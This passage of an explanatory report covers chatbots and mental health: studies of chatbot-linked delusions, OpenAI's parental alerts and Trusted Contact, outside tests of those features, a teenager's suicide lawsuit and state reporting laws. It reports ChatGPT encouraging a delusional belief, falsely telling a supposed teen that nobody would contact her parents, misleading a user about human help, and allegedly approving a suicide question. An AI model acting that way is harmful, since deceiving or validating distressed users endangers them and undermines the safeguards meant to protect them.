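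Two of the researchers read each note independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. The most common problems were delusions (11 patients), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

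The 38 patients are about one in 1,400 of those in the records, but this is not a rate of harm, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. Only 0.23% of the patients had a note that mentioned one, though many more must have used them. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" and attributes part of their increase over time to greater awareness among staff. Nearly all the notes predate the wave of press coverage, so doctors were less likely to have been looking for a condition they had read about. That makes the study more convincing than a later count would be, although the notes are not evidence of how the patients would have fared without a chatbot.

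The review by Dohnány and colleagues reports that its senior author, the Oxford psychiatrist Matthew Nour, and a colleague had seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis and mania at British clinics. It suggests that people with psychosis may be especially susceptible to delusional spirals because they tend to become confident on little evidence, and that isolated people have fewer chances to test an idea on someone else.

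Researchers ran 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each, about a troubling event at work, to test whether a user and a chatbot reinforce each other's paranoia. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with a set level of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. The simulations are useful evidence about how chatbots behave but weak evidence about patients, because a language model played the user and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia.

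Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* describes a 26-year-old medical professional in California who came to believe she could communicate through a chatbot with her brother, who had died three years earlier. In the chat logs, which her doctors read, GPT-4o first told her that it could not replace him. During a night when she did not sleep, its replies became more encouraging, and it told her she was "at the edge of something". Joseph Pierre, the psychiatrist who led the case report, said the belief arose only that night and had "no precursor".

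Unlike most press accounts, the logs show the order of events. But she was grieving, took prescription stimulants and had recently worked a 36-hour shift. Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University psychiatrist who was not involved, thought the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a 2026 case report, likewise treats the chatbot as one of several factors and not the main one.

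### Whether chatbots cause psychosis

Most of the psychiatrists quoted here accept that a chatbot can make an existing delusion worse, but they disagree about whether it can make a healthy person psychotic. Jutla and his Columbia colleagues told Columbia Magazine (*Your Chatbot Is a Terrible Therapist. Here’s Why*, 2026) that they had no reason to think chatbot use alone could do so, and suspected that the people in reported cases were already close to serious illness. Pierre thinks such cases are rare and more likely in people with earlier mental health problems, but sees evidence that they can occur in people with no such history.

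John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, expected a wave of patients after reading the news but did not see one. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), he warns that press reports may omit a family history of schizophrenia or other medical facts. He and two co-authors distinguish four roles that AI can play in a delusion: catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object. A man may believe his phone's chatbot is spying on him even if no chatbot encouraged the delusion, just as people have long had delusions about television. Soelberg's troubles began years before ChatGPT existed, so AI was more likely an amplifier in his case.

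Torous's experience is good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a modest one. Suppose a clinic sees 100 new patients with psychosis a year, half of them chatbot users. If chatbots doubled users' risk, the clinic would see 50 more patients a year, which would be hard to miss. If chatbots raised that risk by a tenth, the clinic would see five more, and nobody would notice. Jim's case also shows that doctors can treat such a patient for months without knowing what he was doing on his laptop. Even patients who mention a chatbot may not say what they told it, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review.

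The reports that Brisson and journalists gathered can't settle whether chatbots contributed to users' illnesses, because some users would have become ill anyway. More than a million people worldwide develop schizophrenia or a related disorder each year, according to Columbia Magazine. If a tenth of the world uses ChatGPT, as Altman estimated, and its users are at average risk, about 100,000 of them would fall ill every year even if chatbots had no effect. The Human Line Project's 414 cases would be about 0.4% of that number. Evidence that chatbots contributed therefore has to come from what the conversations contain, and from cases such as the Californian woman's, in which the timing is known.

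Self-selected reports also leave out the people needed for a comparison. Someone who became psychotic while using a chatbot but blames a divorce will not fill in Brisson's questionnaire, and neither will a heavy user who stayed well. Heavy use can also be an early symptom of illness. A person entering a manic episode often sleeps less and talks more, and a chatbot is available all night. His relatives may reasonably conclude that the chatbot kept him awake when the illness had already begun. The chatbot could still have contributed, since Torous notes that staying up all night and withdrawing from other people can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis.

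A better study would follow a large group of people from before any of them became ill and compare heavy chatbot users with similar people who used them little or not at all. Researchers would need usage records from the companies and diagnoses from health services, with the users' consent. So far the companies have shared little, even with their own advisers. A member of OpenAI's expert council on well-being told the Observer that the council's members did not know how the company had estimated the number of users with signs of psychosis or mania.

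## Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

When Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, the company had no procedure for telling a family that a user seemed suicidal. It has since built two, one for the parents of teenagers and one for adults who choose a contact. In both, a person reads the flagged case and can tell someone close to the user, which did not happen in any of the earlier suicides. But both work only if someone has set them up before the crisis.

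### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced alerts to parents on 29 September 2025 as part of the controls described in *Introducing parental controls* (2025). Either a parent or a teenager can invite the other to connect their ChatGPT accounts, and the other has to accept. Software then looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm. If it finds any, "a small team of specially trained people" reviews the situation. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and push alert, unless the parent has opted out. If the teenager disconnects the accounts, OpenAI tells the parent.

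ChatGPT's alert to parents warns of a safety risk without revealing what the teenager wrote, according to The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025). This protects some of the teenager's privacy, but the parent has to start a difficult conversation without knowing whether the message was a passing remark or a plan.

OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes raise false alarms but argued that this was better than staying silent. Under its policy a month earlier, only the chatbot responded to suicidal users. The company also said it was working out when to call emergency services if it could not reach a parent.

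At first, parents could expect a warning within hours of the software flagging a conversation, according to the blog Awesome Capital (2025). By August 2026, OpenAI aimed to send the warning within an hour of the teenager's message. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said full-time employees reviewed all flagged content first. That month OpenAI also extended the alerts to disordered eating.

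### Trusted Contact

Adults got a similar feature on 7 May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a short message, which says that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks them to check in, but gives no chat details. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour.

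Zane Shamblin's last conversation lasted more than four hours, so an alert sent within an hour would have been fast enough if the software had flagged the conversation early. He had stopped answering his parents but might have named a friend as his trusted contact. Joshua Enneking asked ChatGPT what would make a human read his messages, and he could have set up a real way for that to happen.

But the feature reaches only people who are willing to ask for help in advance. Someone like Alice Carrier, who did not want to inconvenience a friend on the day she died, may not want to name a contact. A user can also remove the contact at any time, including just before a crisis.

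Neither kind of alert lists delusions or mania as a trigger, so Allan Brooks's three weeks of conversations about mathematics would probably not have set one off. Trusted Contact could suit such cases well if OpenAI extended it to cover them. People with bipolar disorder often know when they are well that they will not recognise their next episode, and could ask a sister, for example, to watch for it. But the software would have to recognise mania, which is harder than recognising an explicit statement about suicide.

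### Age estimation and model routing

In January 2026, OpenAI introduced a system that estimates users' ages, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times' *Florida sues OpenAI, CEO Altman over ChatGPT 'endangering kids, deceiving parents'* (2026). Since August, the company has used these estimates for a special mode for minors. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) states that users are automatically placed in this mode if the system estimates that they are under 18 or if they give an age from 13 to 17. Adults placed there by mistake can leave by verifying their age, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

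The teen mode makes ChatGPT more cautious about subjects such as violence, romantic role play and dieting. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that parental controls are separate and still require linked accounts. Without that link, OpenAI may work out that a user is 15 but have no way to contact a parent.

ChatGPT's terms already require parental consent for users aged 13 to 17. If OpenAI collected that consent through a linked account, far more teenagers would have a parent it could warn. Some would lie about their age to avoid this, and others have good reason to fear their parents. OpenAI would need another adult to contact in those cases, perhaps one the teenager chose.

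Model routing, which switches a conversation to a different model, doesn't need a linked account. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would route some sensitive conversations to "reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering. The company said these models applied its safety guidelines more consistently, according to The ICIR's *ChatGPT to introduce parental control features after teenager’s death*. A mistaken switch does little harm because the user only gets an answer from a different model. But routing doesn't bring in another person, and it fails if the software doesn't recognise that a conversation is sensitive. This may have happened when Austin Gordon discussed a children's book.

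Character.AI and Anthropic rely on other measures. Character.AI no longer offers minors open-ended chat, and its weekly summary for parents omits what the child wrote. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults and shows a banner with crisis links. These measures don't require families to link accounts, but they also don't alert relatives that a user may be suicidal.

Common Sense Media (2025), an American nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had all improved their responses to explicit talk of suicide. It also found that the four chatbots still consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions that affect young people.

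### What outside tests found

OpenAI has the records needed to measure its alerts, but outsiders know little about how they perform. Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed the main unknowns in August 2026: how many families had linked accounts, how long alerts took to arrive, how often the system failed to send one, and how well it detected teenagers who were logged out or had given a false age. In October OpenAI released figures on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, including that nearly 1.2 million had used its interactive learning visuals in one week, but Engadget's account of them mentions no count of alerts.

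The available evidence comes from testers posing as teenagers. In October 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) found that alerts about suicide or self-harm frequently arrived more than 24 hours late. The system evidently detected the messages but sent the alerts too slowly for an emergency.

Later tests produced no alerts. In *ChatGPT Safety Notifications*, Nelson (2026) describes linking an account for an invented 13-year-old and sending explicit statements of suicidal intent over several weeks. She used only one account, and she published the test for BrightCanary, which had an interest in the result because it sells its own monitoring app to parents.

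ChatGPT also gave Nelson a false assurance. When she wrote, as the teenager, that she was worried about her parents finding out, it replied, "No one is going to read this and contact your parents." Under OpenAI's policy, a reviewer might have read the conversation and contacted them. ChatGPT had also misled Shamblin about human involvement, by promising human help that did not exist. A teenager who believes that no one will contact their parents, and then learns that someone has, may not confide in anyone again.

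In the largest test, published on 7 October 2026, Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, sometimes for up to an hour, and received no alerts. The organisation rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. It had little obvious reason to be hostile, since OpenAI had consulted it about the parental controls and the OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute that ran the test.

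OpenAI disputed the result. It told Engadget that alerts may take a few hours to become active after a family links accounts, and that a technical issue may have caused a further delay. In a statement to Marketplace for *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), it argued that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. If so, the test could not show whether the alerts worked as designed.

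This plausibly explains the results for new accounts used for an hour, but it doesn't explain Nelson's weeks of silence. It also reveals a weakness in the product, because a parent who links accounts after being frightened by their child one evening will assume the alerts work that night.

When no alert arrives, a tester can't tell whether the software missed the message, a reviewer dismissed it, or the alert was sent but not delivered. Reviewers also face hard choices. One test message quoted in Education Week's *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (2026) was, "If you contact my dad he will def kill me right now." That could be ordinary teenage exaggeration or a report of abuse, and if it is abuse, alerting the father could put the child in danger.

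OpenAI's objection about inactive parental controls doesn't obviously apply to another finding. Common Sense Media wrote 390 prompts about mental health, and three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of them called for a crisis response. ChatGPT gave a hotline number in 33% of those cases before the teen mode launched and in 23% in the teen mode. It also recommended a specific kind of professional less often, in 58% of cases, down from 68%. Some answers improved. In one, ChatGPT recognised dangerous physical symptoms of an eating disorder and advised the supposed teenager to tell her mother and see a doctor.

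Few families might receive an alert even if the software worked well. An alert reaches a parent only if the family has linked accounts, the software detects the danger, and a reviewer passes the alert on. The table multiplies the share of cases that meet each condition, using invented figures because OpenAI has not published real ones.

| Teenagers in danger with linked accounts | Cases the software finds | Cases reviewers pass on | Families warned |
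|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 80% | 6.4% |
| 10% | 100% | 80% | 8% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 32% |

With few accounts linked, persuading more families to sign up would help far more than perfect detection, which would make little difference. The calculation assumes that the three shares are independent, which is probably too optimistic because the teenagers who most want to hide something are also the least likely to accept a parent's invitation.

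### Mathias Habib

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026, almost seven months after the parental alerts started. His parents, Charbel Habib and Soha Samaha, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in October 2026.

By his parents' account, Mathias Habib showed few of the usual signs of danger. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), he had used ChatGPT occasionally for nearly three years, mostly for homework, cameras, hiking routes and classic cars. In January 2026 he decided to read the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius and asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. Over the next three months, his parents allege, it steered him towards Nietzsche, nihilism and existentialism, and presented suicide in a harmful way.

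At about 2:10 a.m. on 30 March, he asked ChatGPT whether he should end his life. Khaberni's *عائلة لبنانية تقاضي OPEN AI*, a Jordanian report that draws on the complaint, states that ChatGPT replied with approval six minutes later and did not end the conversation. Nobody warned his parents. He died 23 days later, and they allege that on his last night ChatGPT helped him schedule an Instagram post to appear after his death.

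A system that looked for heavy use or a rising number of flags, such as the weekly count that would have identified Adam Raine, would probably have missed him. Many bright teenagers read Nietzsche, so treating that as a warning sign would produce an enormous number of false positives. The clear signal was one question, and a rule that sent every such question from a known minor to a reviewer would have caught it.

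The reviewer might still have hesitated to alert a parent, because OpenAI's standard is "acute distress" and a question that follows months of philosophical discussion may seem calm. The earlier messages would have helped only if the reviewer noticed that the chatbot had been making death sound attractive. The Instagram request was also unremarkable on its own, but it would have looked very different alongside the question from 30 March, had the system kept a record of it.

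It is not publicly known whether alerts were switched on for his account. OpenAI offered the controls to all ChatGPT users from the first day, so the family could probably have linked their accounts. Neither LBCI's report nor the press release from the family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) mentions whether they did. Alsumaria's *دعوى قضائية.. عائلة لبنانية تتهم ChatGPT بالمساهمة في وفاة ابنها* reports that the parents learned of the conversations only after his death, but that could be true whether or not the accounts were linked, because linking does not let parents read the chats.

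If the accounts were linked, the software, the reviewers or the delivery of the alert failed. Otherwise, OpenAI had no parent to alert, and the family's complaint is really about a design that left them to decide whether to link accounts. In a statement in LBCI's *عائلة ماتياس حبيب تقاضي OpenAI بتهمة التسبب بوفاته*, the family alleges that ChatGPT had recorded and kept his age. Even without a linked account, OpenAI could have used that information to have ChatGPT answer him much more carefully or ask him to name an adult he trusted.

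LBCI's English report contains no reply from OpenAI. When Florida sued in June over the safety of minors, the company told AFP that it had "industry-leading protections and policies" for minors. No court has tested the Habibs' claims. The family says that Lebanese police found no history of mental illness or family conflict and named the AI conversations as a contributing factor. That finding would not show that ChatGPT was the only cause.

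His father told the news outlet Al Arabiya, in an interview that Khaberni relayed, that the family had eaten lunch together the day before and everything seemed normal. His mother said she had been asleep in the same house. If the parents saw no change in their son, the question he typed on 30 March may have been the only warning anyone could have acted on.

### Reporting under the California and New York laws

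Two US states now require companies that run companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's, SB 243, on 1 January 2026. New York also requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect when users express such thoughts. California requires companies to have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to publish its details on their websites.

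Neither law requires a human to review the conversation or anyone to contact a parent. It is also unclear whether both laws cover ChatGPT. California's definition depends on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which a general assistant arguably can. New York's law applies to systems designed to simulate a human-like relationship, and OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT was not designed for that.

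Only California's law requires figures to be published regularly. From 1 July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. As enacted in October 2025, the law limits the report to three required items: the number of crisis referrals the company issued in the previous calendar year, how it detects and responds to suicidal thoughts, and how it stops the chatbot from discussing suicide.

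A company's count of referrals to crisis services would not include missed cases. If ChatGPT did not refer Mathias Habib to a crisis service on 30 March, that exchange would add nothing to the total for 2026. But OpenAI counted at least 100 suggestions to seek help in Adam Raine's chats, and these could have added dozens of referrals to a company's total. Readers would take those referrals as evidence that the safeguard had worked repeatedly.

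The total is also hard to interpret without the number of people who needed a referral. Suppose users send 1,000 messages that call for one. At the rates Common Sense Media measured, the older ChatGPT would give a hotline number 330 times and the teen mode 230 times. An official who saw the total drop by 100 might conclude that fewer users were in danger. A company could also inflate its total by showing a hotline number to anyone who mentions feeling sad.

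A report that revealed missed cases would have to start from the deaths and suicide attempts a company learns of. For each one, the company could state whether its software had flagged the account, whether a person had read the messages and how long that took. Companies would not learn of every death, and they would have to anonymise the details carefully. For now, families have to seek those answers in court. California's law lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but a company could publish a protocol, follow it and still miss a suicidal user without breaking the law.
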